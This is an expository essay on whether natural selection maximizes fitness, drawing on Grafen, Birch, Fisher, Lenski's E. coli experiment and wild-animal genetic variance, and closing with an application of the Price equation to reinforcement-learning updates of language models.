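If the same model starts with only heterozygotes, every individual has the best phenotype, so there is neither scope nor potential for selection. But half of the heterozygotes' offspring are homozygotes.

| Generation | Frequency of the sickle allele | Newborns with the best phenotype | Mean fitness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 100% | 1.00 |
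| 1 | 0.50 | 50% | 0.75 |
| 2 | 0.40 | 48% | 0.80 |
| 3 | 0.34 | 45% | 0.82 |
| Eventually | 0.20 | 32% | 0.84 |

The first drop comes from the way sexual reproduction distributes genes to offspring. Selection does not cause it, because all individuals in generation 0 are equally fit. From generation 1 onward, selection raises mean fitness but reduces the share of individuals with the best phenotype, so raising the mean can move a population away from individual optimality.

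Birch concludes that lacking scope and potential is neither necessary nor sufficient for a population to be at a stable equilibrium. The settled population is stable although it has both, and the population of heterozygotes is unstable although it has neither. So MAX-C does not follow from Grafen's links, even with his assumptions of fair inheritance and no mutation. The links connect optimality only to the absence of scope and potential, and Birch doubts that this helps ecologists much, because they want to know about stable populations.

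Grafen had discussed both kinds of case himself, and conceded in 2014 that the way the links hold in them seems to contain "an element of evasion". In *Fitness maximization*, Birch reads Grafen more sympathetically, as defining a new kind of equilibrium that depends on phenotypes as well as gene frequencies. MAX-C is true of such equilibria, but whether evolving populations tend to reach them remains an open question. This reading is fair to the mathematics, but it also counts generation 0 in the table as an equilibrium, even though that population loses half of its optimal individuals in one generation.

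### Streetcar theory

In 1996, the theoretical biologist Peter Hammerstein defended a version of MAX-C by considering evolution over a longer period. He compared an evolving population to a streetcar that makes several temporary stops before its final one. Genetic details determine where the temporary stops are, and the final stop depends mainly on which phenotypes do best. The sickle-cell equilibrium is a temporary stop. If a mutation produces an allele that gives resistance without anemia, the population starts moving again, and in our model it continues until everyone has a fitness of 1.

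Hammerstein argued that the final stop must be a *Nash equilibrium*, where each individual's phenotype is a best response to what the others are doing. His argument is a good one for MAX-C if "stable" there means stable against all the mutants that are likely to appear in the long run. But Grafen can't use it, because his model has no mutation to move a population away from the sickle-cell equilibrium.

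The argument also describes the final stop without showing that a population will reach it. Whether it does depends on how often useful mutations arise and how long the environment stays the same. The geneticists Ilan Eshel and Marcus Feldman, whom Birch quotes, derived related results and noted the same limit. Their results predict optimal behavior only if selection on a trait does not change during the slow passage from one genetic equilibrium to the next. Eshel and Feldman expect a population that has recently colonized a new niche to be near a short-term equilibrium but not a long-term one.

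A model in Grafen (2020), *A simple completion of Fisher's fundamental theorem of natural selection*, gives an idea of what happens when the environment keeps changing. The best value of some trait, such as body size, moves at a steady speed λ. The population's average follows it, and eventually trails behind by a constant distance:

lag = λτ/μ

Here τ is larger when selection is weaker, and μ is larger when mutation supplies more heritable variation. The lag doubles if the environment changes twice as fast. Selection never stops in this model, but its benefit in each generation only cancels the harm from the moving optimum, so the average individual never reaches it.

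### Whether selection pushes in the right direction

Selection may move populations toward an optimum even if it does not end at one. In the simplest models, it reliably raises mean fitness. These models have one gene, random mating, and genotypes that differ only in survival and whose fitness does not depend on how common they are. The sickle-cell model meets these conditions, so mean fitness rose in every generation after the first. But Birch notes that the result does not hold in general if any of these conditions is relaxed.

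In 1964 the statistician P. A. P. Moran showed that selection on two genes can fail to maximize mean fitness. *The Effect of Epistasis in the Standard Two-Locus Model* (Deakin, 1973) lists three of his results: allele frequencies do not determine mean fitness, a population can stop evolving at a point where mean fitness is not stationary, and mean fitness can fall from one generation to the next.

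An invented example illustrates the first and the last of these. Some haploid organisms have two genes, with alleles A or a and B or b. The combinations AB and ab work well and have a fitness of 1, while Ab and aB have a fitness of 0.5. The population starts with equal numbers of AB and ab, and each offspring takes each gene at random from one of its two parents. A quarter of the offspring are then mismatched, and mean fitness falls from 1 to 0.875. Selection removes some of the mismatched individuals, but the next round of mating produces more, so mean fitness falls again, to 0.839. It levels off at about 0.82. All four alleles keep a frequency of exactly 0.5 throughout. (This balance is fragile. If AB became slightly more common than ab, it would take over and mean fitness would return to 1.)

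Selection acts on how well a gene's carriers are doing now, but in the next generation the gene may be combined with other genes that make its carriers less fit. Birch stresses that populations in such models need not stop at even a local peak of mean fitness and can stop on a slope or in a valley.

Mean fitness can also fall when only one gene matters, if the success of a behavior depends on how common it is. Suppose animals meet in random pairs. Two cooperators leave 3 offspring each and two cheats leave 2 each, but when a cheat meets a cooperator, the cheat leaves 4 and the cooperator leaves 1. Whoever the partner is, a cheat leaves one more offspring than a cooperator would. Cheating therefore takes over, and the average falls from 3 offspring to 2. This is a counterexample to MAX-B, the claim that selection drives mean fitness up, but not to MAX-D, because selection drives the population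 to a point where every animal makes its best response.

MAX-D fails if no behavior stays best for long. Suppose there are three types of animal, rock, paper and scissors, which beat each other as in the game. An animal leaves 3 offspring when it meets a type it beats, 2 when it meets its own type, and 1 when it meets a type that beats it. In a population that is 80% rock, 10% paper and 10% scissors, paper types average 2.7 offspring, rock types 2.0, and scissors types 1.3. Paper spreads, but once it is common, scissors do best, and once scissors are common, rock does best again. The average number of offspring across the whole population stays at exactly 2 throughout.

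Some real populations resemble this game. Male side-blotched lizards come in three types, with yellow, blue or orange throats (Hilbe, 2025, *An introduction to evolutionary game theory*). Each type does well when a particular one of the others is common.

Cyclic relationships between types can keep a population's mean fitness below its maximum even at equilibrium. In *Adaptive Fitness Landscape for Replicator Systems*, Bratus, Novozhilov and Semenov (2017) analyze a model with three types, in which the first reproduces faster when the third is common, the second when the first is common, and the third when the second is common. With the rates they chose, any population that contains all three types settles at the same mixture, where mean fitness is about 3% below the highest value possible for a mixture of the three. Selection alone would move a population away from that maximum.

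Grafen's 2002 proofs exclude such cases by assuming that an individual's success does not depend on how common its phenotype is. Andy Gardner and John Welch suggested in 2011 treating the current mix of phenotypes as part of the environment that all individuals share. The links would then hold in each generation, but what counts as optimal could change between generations. Birch argues that Links 2 and 3 do not support MAX-D, because they hold whether or not a population ever approaches an optimum.

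### Fisher's fundamental theorem

Fisher's fundamental theorem appears to contradict these examples of falling mean fitness. According to the theorem, selection raises mean fitness by an amount equal to the heritable variance in fitness, which can't be negative.

On the old reading of Fisher's fundamental theorem, mean fitness never falls. The geneticist Sewall Wright took the theorem to describe populations climbing by the steepest route to peaks of mean fitness. Fisher objected strongly, and in 1941 he constructed an example in which mean fitness declines. Even if the old reading had been right, it would not have established MAX-A, because a quantity that never falls can still level off below its maximum.

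The new reading comes from George Price, who proposed in 1972 that the theorem concerns only part of the change in mean fitness. Frank (2026), in *Causal attribution by the chain rule*, shows how simple the division is. Let pᵢ be the frequency of gene *i*, and let bᵢ be its *average effect*, which is roughly the difference that a copy makes to fitness in the present population. Mean fitness is the sum of all the bᵢpᵢ, including a baseline that everyone shares, so its change has two parts:

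Δw̄ = Σ bᵢΔpᵢ + Σ pᵢ′Δbᵢ

The first sum is the change that would result if gene frequencies changed but the genes' average effects did not. It equals the heritable variance in fitness (divided by mean fitness, if that is not 1). The second sum is the part due to changes in the average effects and the baseline.

When half the population cheats, cooperators leave 2 offspring on average and cheats leave 3, so mean fitness is 2.5. The frequency of cheating rises from 0.5 to 0.6. Since a gene for cheating adds one offspring, the first sum is +0.1. The variance in fitness is 0.25, and dividing it by the mean of 2.5 also gives 0.1, in agreement with the theorem. But every animal now meets fewer cooperators and leaves 0.2 fewer offspring, so the second sum is −0.2. The two sums add to −0.1, so mean fitness falls from 2.5 to 2.4.

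Everyone accepts this arithmetic. The dispute is over whether the +0.1 is the part of the change that natural selection causes. Birch denies this because selection also caused the loss of 0.2. There were fewer cooperators to meet only because selection had favored the cheats. In 2008 the philosopher Samir Okasha suggested repairing the principle by describing the +0.1 as the change selection would cause in a constant environment, where the environment includes all the other genes. Birch replies that when the average effects depend on gene frequencies, selection cannot act in such an environment without changing it. The repaired principle would then apply only where mean fitness was going to rise anyway.

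Grafen takes Fisher's side. Fisher wanted to show that natural selection is an improving process, which requires some way to separate its effect from everything else, and Grafen complains that Fisher's critics have not offered another. Fisher did not neglect the rest of the change. Ten pages after the theorem he gave a formula for the total:

dM/dt = W − D − M/C

Here M is mean fitness, W is the heritable variance in fitness, and D is the rate at which the environment deteriorates. The last term, in which C is a constant, is the effect of crowding. Grafen's more detailed model confirms these terms but adds two that Fisher missed. One is a gain from *stabilizing selection*, which removes extreme values of a trait at both ends. So even on Grafen's account, W is not quite the whole effect of selection on mean fitness, and the theorem covers only selection that moves traits in one direction.

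Frank finds some logic in Fisher's choice because parents pass on their genes but not their combinations of genes, which mating breaks up. A change in gene frequency is therefore the effect of selection that reaches the next generation most directly. Frank compares this to gradient descent, which also calculates the effect of changing each parameter while holding the others fixed. But Frank sees no way to settle the dispute and recommends understanding both positions. The population geneticist Warren Ewens interprets Fisher's partial change more neutrally, as the part we can calculate without knowing who mates with whom.

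The two sides agree on the total change, which determines whether a population approaches an optimum. If the first sum is always positive but the second can outweigh it, the theorem does not show that mean fitness will rise. Some of Fisher's defenders make a weaker claim. According to *The purpose of adaptation*, the theorem supports the view that maximizing fitness will appear to be organisms' purpose, but not that they will necessarily achieve it.

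### Whether near-optimality is the normal case

In 2014, Grafen described "a very general expectation" of near-maximization but made an exception for "particular kinds of circumstances", such as heterozygote advantage. This position would be reasonable if there were grounds for thinking that such circumstances are rare, and Okasha and Paternotte ask what those grounds are. Fitness often depends on interactions between the two copies of a gene and between different genes.

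They also note that ecologists who treat animals as maximizers assume that the way organisms develop does not greatly restrict the phenotypes available to selection, and that genetics will not prevent the best phenotype from taking over. Grafen's links hold whether these assumptions are true or false, so the links can't be evidence for them. Okasha and Paternotte allow that the success of research based on them may show that exceptions are rare. That is plausible, but then the evidence for near-maximization comes from the research, not the links.

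Grafen tried to separate ordinary cases from exceptional ones by asking whether the links hold "trivially". An "if x, then y" statement holds trivially when x is false. But every population meets the condition of exactly one of the first three links, so the other two hold trivially in any population, including the best-adapted one.

Okasha and Paternotte do see a use for the links, as conditions that any definition of fitness should meet. Link 3 considerably narrows the choice among the many definitions biologists have proposed, a choice that often looks like a matter of taste. If two quantities, F and G, both satisfy Link 3, they must have the same covariance with every p-score, so the covariance of F − G with every p-score is zero. Since p-scores can be hypothetical, we can choose F − G itself as one. Its covariance with itself, which is its variance, must then be zero, so F and G differ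 only by a constant. If individuals score 1, 2, 2 and 3 on one measure that satisfies Link 3, they could score 11, 12, 12 and 13 on another, but not 1, 2, 2 and 4.

The links assume little, which is an advantage for this purpose. They can help identify the quantity an optimal organism would maximize in any population that meets Grafen's conditions.

### Principles that hold under stated conditions

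Birch suggests that biologists look for the conditions under which particular maximization principles hold, instead of for one principle that holds everywhere. Some traits come close to the best feasible version. If selection produces such traits only under special conditions, those conditions probably existed while the traits evolved, and biologists can look for evidence of them. The conditions might concern how animals choose mates, how often mutations occur, or how individuals interact.

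The mathematics of evolving populations provides a few such principles. Bratus and colleagues cite one that applies when members of a population meet at random. Mean fitness never falls if both types in each meeting get the same payoff. The cheats and cooperators don't satisfy this condition, because a cheat gets 4 when the cooperator it meets gets 1. Rock-paper-scissors doesn't satisfy it either.

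Birch (2017), in *The inclusive fitness controversy*, argues that when complex traits build up through many mutations, each with a very small effect, selection favors a mutation if and only if it raises its bearer's inclusive fitness. Fisher had argued that useful mutations are mostly of this kind, by analogy with focusing a microscope. A tiny turn of the knob in a random direction has about an even chance of improving the focus, while a large turn will probably overshoot. Later work showed that mutations with larger effects can matter more when a population is still far from the optimum.

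Inclusive fitness, unlike an animal's own number of offspring, is therefore a consistent standard of improvement throughout the process. Selection may first favor mutations that benefit the animal itself, then mutations that make it help its relatives but leave it with fewer offspring, and then mutations that reduce this loss. All of these mutations raise the animal's inclusive fitness. Birch adds that a standard of improvement does not guarantee that improvements will accumulate. The environment may change too soon, chance may eliminate good mutations, or the genetics may prevent them from accumulating, and we can't determine from theory alone how often these things happen.

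Most ecologists have to work without detailed knowledge of the genes behind the behavior they study. In 1984 Grafen named their working assumption the *phenotypic gambit*, a bet that they can understand how a trait evolved without knowing its genetics. Birch accepts the bet as a source of hypotheses and thinks it has produced many good ones. But a true hypothesis obtained this way may be true by luck, so Birch would not count it as knowledge until someone has checked that it is compatible with the trait's genetics.

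## How far living populations are from the point where selection stops

A population should be most likely to settle at an optimum after a very long time in an unchanging environment. In 1988 the evolutionary biologist Richard Lenski began growing twelve populations of the bacterium *Escherichia coli* in constant conditions, and their fitness was still rising 60,000 generations later. Wild animals live in far less stable conditions, and the largest set of estimates suggests that selection is changing many of their populations too.

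### Twelve flasks of bacteria

Each population lives in a flask of dilute glucose solution. Every day a researcher transfers 1% of the cells to fresh solution, where they multiply a hundredfold, over about 6.6 generations, before the glucose runs out. These bacteria do not exchange genes, so mutation supplies all the variation, as Lenski explains in *What is adaptation by natural selection?* The researchers freeze samples every 500 generations and can revive them. The experiment resumed at 82,000 generations in September 2025, after moving from Texas back to Michigan (Barrick 2025, *Return of the coli*).

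The researchers measure fitness by mixing an evolved population with a reference strain, counting both, letting them grow together under the usual conditions, and counting them again. Relative fitness is the ratio of the two growth rates. If the evolved cells multiply 150-fold in a day while an ancestral reference strain multiplies 50-fold, their relative fitness is ln 150 / ln 50, or about 1.28. To tell the competitors apart, the researchers use a genetic marker that makes colonies red or white on a test plate but has no effect on fitness in the flasks.

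According to the review *Microbial Experimental Evolution*, a biologist in the late 1990s might have expected these populations to reach an optimum within a few thousand generations. Wiser, Ribeck and Lenski (2013), in *Long-term dynamics of adaptation in asexual populations*, examined the first 50,000 generations and compared two curves:

with a ceiling: w = 1 + 0.7007t/(t + 4431)

power law: w = (0.00515t + 1)^0.095

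Here w is average fitness relative to the ancestor and t is the number of generations. The first curve can never exceed 1.7007, while the second has no limit. They are hard to tell apart early on:

| Generation | Curve with a ceiling | Power law |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1.49 | 1.46 |
| 20,000 | 1.57 | 1.55 |
| 60,000 | 1.65 | 1.72 |
| 1,000,000 | 1.70 | 2.25 |

Both curves fitted the data well, but the power law fitted much better. When the researchers used only the first 20,000 generations to predict the rest, the power law was accurate and the other curve predicted too little improvement.

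In *Sustained fitness gains and variability in fitness trajectories* (2015), Lenski, Wiser and colleagues extended the test to 60,000 generations. They left out three populations in which the standard fitness measurement no longer works. For the other nine, they set up 1,134 competitions against a strain from generation 40,000 of one of the populations. Average fitness rose by 5.1% between generations 40,000 and 60,000. The power law had predicted a rise of 3.9%, and the curve with a ceiling had predicted 1.3%.

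At generation 40,000, these populations were on average at least 5% below a fitness they could reach in the same environment. In Grafen's terms, they still had potential for selection. We can't put an upper limit on the shortfall, because a curve with a much higher ceiling could fit the same data. But the power law's predictions aren't absurd, since extrapolating it over millions of generations gives growth rates that some other bacteria already achieve in ideal conditions.

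### How gains can shrink without ending

Under the power law, once many generations have passed, fitness rises by about 7% each time the number of generations doubles. For example, it rises by about 7% between generations 10,000 and 20,000, and by about 7% again between generations 20,000 and 40,000. Fitness therefore increases without limit, even though the gain per generation falls toward zero.

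Wiser and colleagues derived this pattern from a model with two main features. One is *diminishing-returns epistasis*, the tendency of a beneficial mutation to help less in a cell that is already fitter. The other is *clonal interference*, the competition between lineages that carry different beneficial mutations. Bacteria that do not exchange genes cannot combine these mutations, so one is usually lost. The curve alone is weak evidence for this explanation. *The impact of macroscopic epistasis on long-term evolutionary dynamics* (2014) finds that models without direct interaction between mutations can also produce slowing gains.

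A population can improve slowly even when it is far from an optimum. At generation 40,000, Ara+1 had the lowest fitness of the nine populations and perhaps the most room to improve, but it gained the least over the next 20,000 generations, about 2.5%. Lenski and colleagues infer that its earlier mutations left it with fewer or smaller improvements within reach.

Fink and Manhart (2026), in *Quantifying microbial fitness in high-throughput experiments*, reanalyzed the data from the first 50,000 generations and found the same long-term upward trend when they measured the fitness advantage per daily cycle instead of per generation. But the two measures rank the twelve populations differently at almost every time point, and they give different answers for which population is the fittest overall. So which population is closest to the optimum depends on the measure, even in this very simple environment.

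Signs of selection continue well past generation 60,000. In 2024 Alexa Morton, the laboratory's manager, noticed that one population's colonies were changing from white to red. About one colony in a hundred was red at generation 80,000, about half were at 80,500, and all 54 colonies were at 80,767. The color mutation is neutral in the flasks, so Morton inferred that it was spreading together with at least one beneficial mutation.

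### The citrate eaters

The flasks also contain citrate, which helps the cells obtain iron. *E. coli* normally cannot use citrate as food when oxygen is present. In 2003, after about 31,000 generations, cells in one flask began to do so, according to Michigan State University's *'Evolution under a microscope' going strong at MSU* (2025). Citrate was much more plentiful than glucose, and the flask became visibly cloudier. None of the other eleven populations has evolved this ability, although their flasks have contained citrate since 1988.

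In 2008 Zachary Blount, Christina Borland and Lenski tested two explanations. Citrate use might require a single, extremely rare mutation that could have happened at any time, or it might depend on earlier mutations that this population happened to have. They revived frozen cells from different points in the population's history and let them evolve again. If one rare mutation were enough, cells from every period should have had the same small chance of evolving citrate use. But no citrate users appeared among 8.4 trillion ancestral cells, or among 9 trillion cells grown from samples of the first 15,000 generations. Later samples produced them significantly more often, though still rarely.

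Quandt, Gollihar and colleagues (2015), in *Fine-tuning citrate synthase flux potentiates and refines metabolic innovation*, identified one of the earlier mutations. It helped cells grow on acetate before any could eat citrate, and later it helped keep the first, inefficient citrate users from dying out. Leon, D'Alton and colleagues (2018), in *Innovation in an E. coli evolution experiment*, add that a lineage had to keep its potential to evolve citrate use until competition from other lineages had subsided. *Escherichia coli adaptation under prolonged resource exhaustion is characterized by extreme parallelism* reports that dependence on earlier mutations was also frequent in starving populations, even though those populations evolved in very similar ways.

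Minnich and Hovde (2025), in *Evolutionary poker lacks a full deck when modelling the LTEE Cit+ phenotype*, are more skeptical about the role of history. Their group had obtained citrate-eating *E. coli* by selecting for the trait directly, and found the same kinds of genetic change as in Lenski's flask. This result is good evidence that the trait is not inherently hard to evolve, and that the wait was so long partly because of the conditions in the flasks. It does not explain why later cells did better than earlier ones in the replays, where the difference between them was their history.

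How close the other eleven populations are to an optimum depends on whether citrate use counts as one of their available options. If it does, they have been missing a large source of food for the whole experiment, however slowly their fitness is now rising. If the options include only changes that one likely mutation could produce, the shortfall may be much smaller. In the population that did evolve citrate use, the new ability created more room for improvement, because its metabolism was adapted to glucose and built cells from citrate inefficiently.

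### Genetic variance in fitness in wild animals

Biologists can estimate how much selection is changing a wild population, such as sheep, now, even though they can't follow it for 60,000 generations. To do this, they estimate the *additive genetic variance* in relative fitness, which is the variance of the heritable part of fitness in Fisher's theorem. A value of 0.1 means that selection alone would raise mean fitness by 10% in one generation.

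In *Genetic variance in fitness indicates rapid contemporary adaptive evolution in wild animals*, Bonnet, Morrissey and colleagues (2022) estimated the genetic variance in fitness for 19 populations of 15 species (six birds and nine mammals). Field researchers had followed these populations for 11 to 63 years and recorded 249,430 individuals. The measure of fitness was the number of offspring an animal produced in its lifetime, whether or not those offspring survived.

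Most of the animals left few or no offspring, while a small number left many, and much of this difference was luck. Bonnet and colleagues used family trees to separate the effects of genes from luck. If genes affect fitness, close relatives should have more similar numbers of offspring than distant relatives. The statistical model allowed for the excess of animals with no offspring and for other reasons relatives might be alike, such as having the same mother or being born in the same year.

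The average estimate was 0.185 (95% credible interval 0.088 to 0.303), about twice that of previous studies, and the median was 0.100. Individual populations ranged from 0.003 to 0.497, and about half of them showed clear evidence of a nonzero value. On average, genes accounted for only about 3% of the total variation in fitness, but the total is so large that this small share can still be enough for rapid evolution.

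Nonzero additive genetic variance in fitness implies scope for selection, because the heritable part of fitness is a p-score. By Grafen's Link 1, some individuals therefore lack the best available phenotype. Raw differences in offspring number don't show this, because animals with equally good phenotypes can leave different numbers of offspring by luck.

The populations whose estimated additive genetic variance in fitness is near zero need not consist of optimal animals. This variance is zero in the sickle-cell population at equilibrium, even though most of its members are suboptimal.

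*The quantitative genetics of fitness in a wild seabird* (Moiron, Charmantier and Bouwhuis, 2022) used 28 years of data on about 6,000 common terns and estimated heritable variation in fitness at effectively zero, but with high uncertainty. *Lifetime fitness and annual survival are heritable and highly genetically correlated*, a study of wild female baboons in Kenya, estimated that 25% of the variation in lifetime breeding success was heritable. The baboons' traits had changed more slowly than this estimate would predict, either because environmental effects masked genetic change or because the animals' social lives inflated the estimate.

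### Why selection does not use up the variance

A 10% gain in every generation would multiply mean fitness by 2.6 in ten generations. The populations would then grow extremely fast, but none of the 19 did. Bonnet and colleagues conclude that other processes must have canceled the gains, and they name mutation, the arrival of genes from other populations, and environmental change.

Theory predicts that steady selection in one direction should use up the genetic variance in fitness, as McFarlane, Gorrell and colleagues (2014) note in their red squirrel study, *Very low levels of direct additive genetic variance in fitness*. Mutation keeps adding variance, mostly through harmful variants. Suppose each animal has one new harmful mutation on average, and each such mutation lowers fitness by 2%. Mean fitness then falls by about 2% per generation unless selection removes the mutations as fast as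 they arise. By Fisher's theorem, offsetting this decline requires a genetic variance in fitness of about 0.02, so a population with that much variance can be under continual selection without its mean fitness rising.

Sustaining a variance of 0.185 in this way would take about nine new mutations of that kind per animal. The real numbers are uncertain, but unless harmful mutations are much more common or more severe than in this example, something else must be maintaining the larger variances.

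A changing environment could do so, because it changes which genes are useful. A gene for tolerating drought may make little difference for decades and then determine which individuals survive a dry year. *Realization of ongoing evolutionary adaptation in the field* lists populations that adapted to drought, new predators, herbicides or metals in the soil within 5 to 20 generations, so they must already have had genetic variation that was useful in the new conditions. If the environment keeps changing, a population may never catch up, as in Grafen's model of a moving best value. The environment also includes other species, which are evolving too.

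### Judging distance trait by trait

Biologists can reasonably treat many traits as close to optimal even when fitness as a whole is far from any maximum. A rod cell in the human retina can respond to a single photon, the smallest possible amount of light. Its sensitivity can be near its limit while resistance to a new disease is still evolving quickly. Other features of the same eye may be less close to optimal. The human eye has a blind spot where the optic nerve passes through the retina, while octopus eyes do not. Whether that counts as a shortfall depends on whether vertebrates could evolve an eye without one.

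This is a good reply to anyone who infers from the variance in fitness that no trait is near its optimum. But it limits the claim to one trait, with the rest of the animal held fixed, because the best value of that trait may depend on others. Grafen's Links 1 and 4 concern an individual's overall success, so to apply them to one trait, biologists need an optimization program whose options differ only in that trait.

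The data on wild animals fit this picture up to a point. A single trait cannot respond to selection faster than a limit set by the variance in fitness:

maximum response = √(heritability of the trait × additive genetic variance in fitness)

With a typical heritability of 0.3 and an additive genetic variance in relative fitness of 0.185, a trait can change by at most 0.24 standard deviations per generation. Measured traits in nature rarely change by more than 0.03. Many of them may therefore be nearly stationary while fitness evolves, but Bonnet and colleagues suggest that selection may instead be spread over many traits that each change a little, or that environmental effects may hide genetic change.

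Whether one trait gets far ahead of the others also depends on how many traits each mutation affects. Kim, Ardell and Kryazhimskiy (2026), in *Module-Selection Balance in the Evolution of Modular Organisms*, model an organism with two traits, each with a best value. Suppose selection on one trait is four times as strong as on the other, both start equally far from their best values, and beneficial mutations spread one at a time. If every mutation affects both traits, then when the weakly selected trait has a tenth of its initial distance left, the strongly selected one has a ten-thousandth. If each mutation affects only one trait, the strongly selected one has 1/37 left at that point. As the strongly selected trait nears its best value, mutations that improve it become rarer and less beneficial, which gives the other trait time to catch up. In the long run, the strongly selected trait stays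 about a quarter as far from its best value as the other, and both continue to improve.

Kim and colleagues argue that real organisms are more like the second case, and they looked for evidence in Lenski's bacteria. If many traits eventually improve together, useful mutations should be spread over more genes over time. In six populations with normal mutation rates, the effective number of genes with new mutations rose from about 55 to about 85 by generation 17,500 and then stayed roughly constant. This supports their argument only indirectly, because the data cover mutations rather than traits.

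A trait can also stop improving before it is close to its optimum. In another experiment, which Kim and colleagues cite, *E. coli* with defective protein-making machinery sometimes failed to repair it, even though useful mutations were available, because mutations elsewhere in the genome gave larger benefits and outcompeted them. Even the direction of improvement can be hard to see. Bonnet, Wandeler and colleagues (2017), in *Bigger Is Fitter?*, studied a wild rodent population in which heavier animals had higher fitness, but found that the population was adapting by evolving lower body mass. To show that a trait is near its optimum, biologists therefore need to compare it with specific alternatives, because neither its stability nor its correlation with fitness is enough.

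## The Price equation applied to reinforcement learning

Biologists have to use family trees and counts of offspring to estimate how selection is changing a wild population. People who train a language model can measure change more directly, by saving a copy of the model after every update and calculating how probable any given answer was before and after the update. Soubki and colleagues use such records to write the Price equation for a training step. Like Grafen's Link 3, their equation holds however far the model is from a maximum.

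### A training step as a generation

Recall that the population consists of pairs of a prompt *x* and an answer *a*, and that a pair's relative fitness is its new probability divided by its old one:

ω(x, a) = Pr′(x, a)/Pr(x, a)

A *trait* is any score s(x, a) assigned to a pair, such as 1 for a polite answer and 0 for a curt one. It has the same role as Grafen's p-score. The trait's average is T = E[s], where E averages over all pairs, weighted by their old probabilities.

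After the update we need to weight by the new probabilities instead, which we can do by multiplying each old probability by ω. If the score itself changes by Δs, the new level is E[ω(s + Δs)], so the change is

ΔT = E[ωs] − E[s] + E[ωΔs]

The new probabilities add up to 1, so the average of ω is 1, and E[s] is the same as E[ω]E[s]. The first two terms are therefore a covariance:

ΔT = Cov(ω, s) + E[ωΔs]

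As in biology, the covariance is the selection term and the rest is the transmission term. The derivation requires only that no answer goes from zero to nonzero probability in a single update. Language models normally meet this condition because they give every answer a nonzero probability.

Suppose that an update makes correct answers 20% more probable and wrong answers 20% less probable:

| Answer | Old probability | ω | New probability |
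|---|---|---|---|
| Correct and polite | 0.30 | 1.2 | 0.36 |
| Correct and curt | 0.20 | 1.2 | 0.24 |
| Wrong and polite | 0.10 | 0.8 | 0.08 |
| Wrong and curt | 0.40 | 0.8 | 0.32 |

Correct answers rise from 50% to 60%. Although the reward did not depend on politeness, polite answers also rise, from 40% to 44%, because correct answers were more often polite than wrong ones. Soubki and colleagues call this *trait hitchhiking*, in which a trait that the reward does not explicitly target becomes more or less common as training redistributes probability among answers.

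The transmission term is zero in this example because a polite answer stays polite whichever version of the model writes it. The term matters for traits inside the model, because an update can change how the model represents the same text.

The Price equation holds for any update, including one that makes the model worse. Relative fitness is defined by how the probabilities changed, so an update that made wrong answers more common would give them a high fitness. Whether training raises the reward depends on the algorithm and does not follow from the equation.

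### Two experiments on hitchhiking

The experiments use *group relative policy optimization* (GRPO) or a simplified version of it. This is the kind of training step described earlier, in which the algorithm compares the rewards of several answers to the same prompt. Here each group has eight answers, and the algorithm gives each one an *advantage*:

advantage = (reward − average reward in the group)/(standard deviation of rewards in the group)

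Answers with a positive advantage become more probable.

The simplest experiment used a table instead of a neural network, with a separate probability for each of 16 answers to each of 512 prompts. Every answer had a hidden quality that determined its chance of a reward. It also had a trait, either present or absent, that was correlated with quality but had no effect on the reward. Over 2,000 updates, the trait became more common when the correlation was positive and less common when it was negative. The Price equation reproduced the trait's frequency over time exactly, but this agreement only checks the arithmetic, because the equation is an identity when the table is complete.

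A language model can produce too many different answers to list, so the researchers estimated the covariance from samples. They did this in the arithmetic experiment mentioned earlier, which used a small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, and questions with four options. Except in one set of runs, each prompt included a hint, such as a user's guess that the answer was B. The hints were right 10%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 90% of the time, depending on the run, but the reward depended only on whether the model's answer was correct.

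To measure how far a model followed hints, the researchers asked it 512 questions twice, each time with a different wrong hint. A model that ignores hints answers the same way both times and scores 0, while one that always copies them scores 1. After 100 updates, models trained with hints that were right at least half the time followed almost every wrong hint. In the 10%, 25% and no-hint runs, the hints had almost no effect. The Price estimate came within 0.033 of the measured change in every condition, on average over three runs. This tests the sampling method but, again, not the equation.

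Soubki and colleagues compare hitchhiking to the long tail of the widowbird, which they describe as correlated with reproductive success without causing it. Hint-following, however, spreads because it earns reward. With four options, guessing is right 25% of the time, so a model that can't do the arithmetic doubles its score by copying hints that are right half the time. The red color in Lenski's bacteria, which spread with a beneficial mutation but did nothing itself, is closer to what biologists mean by hitchhiking.

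### When average reward rises at the rate of its variance

To find out whether training raises the reward, we can treat the reward itself as the trait and add an assumption about the update. The simplest assumption is that each answer's probability grows in proportion to how far its reward exceeds the average:

dpᵢ/dt = pᵢ(rᵢ − r̄)

Here pᵢ is the probability of answer *i* to some prompt, rᵢ is its reward, r̄ is the model's average reward on that prompt, and t is training time. This is the *replicator equation*, a standard model of selection in evolutionary game theory. The average reward then changes at the rate

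dr̄/dt = Σ rᵢpᵢ(rᵢ − r̄) = Σ pᵢrᵢ² − r̄² = Var(r)

The average reward rises at a rate equal to the variance in reward. If three answers worth 0, 0.5 and 1 are equally probable, the variance is 1/6. A step of 0.1 should therefore raise the average from 0.5 to about 0.5167.

This has the same form as Fisher's fundamental theorem, but it covers the whole change in the average. In the example of cooperators and cheats, selection lowered mean fitness because an animal's success depended on how many others cheated. An answer's reward usually does not depend on how common the answer is, although training in which models play games against one another is an exception. The best answer's probability also rises throughout training, because its reward stays above the average until the model gives only best answers. In this idealized setting, the training counterparts of both MAX-B and MAX-D are true.

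Suppose the best answer earns 1, every other answer earns 0, and the model starts with a one-in-a-million chance of giving the best answer. It gives that answer 2% of the time after 10 units of training time, 55% after 14, and 99.8% after 20. If developers stop at 10, the model still gives a wrong answer 98% of the time, even though every moment of training moved it toward the maximum.

Some algorithms follow the replicator equation closely. A *natural gradient* update measures the size of a step by how much it changes the model's output probabilities, whereas ordinary gradient methods measure how much it changes the parameters. *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* (Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues, 2026) shows that natural gradient updates give exactly the replicator equation when a model chooses among a fixed set of options, each with an adjustable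 weight. For updates of finite size, *Why Policy Gradient Algorithms Work for Undiscounted Total-Reward MDPs* (2025) gives the corresponding rule, which multiplies each option's probability by an exponential function of its expected reward, then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1.

Ordinary gradient updates include an extra factor, the option's own probability, so they raise rare options much more slowly. In the example above, the replicator equation takes about 14 units of time to raise the best answer's probability from one in a million to 50%, while ordinary gradient ascent at the same learning rate takes about 500,000.

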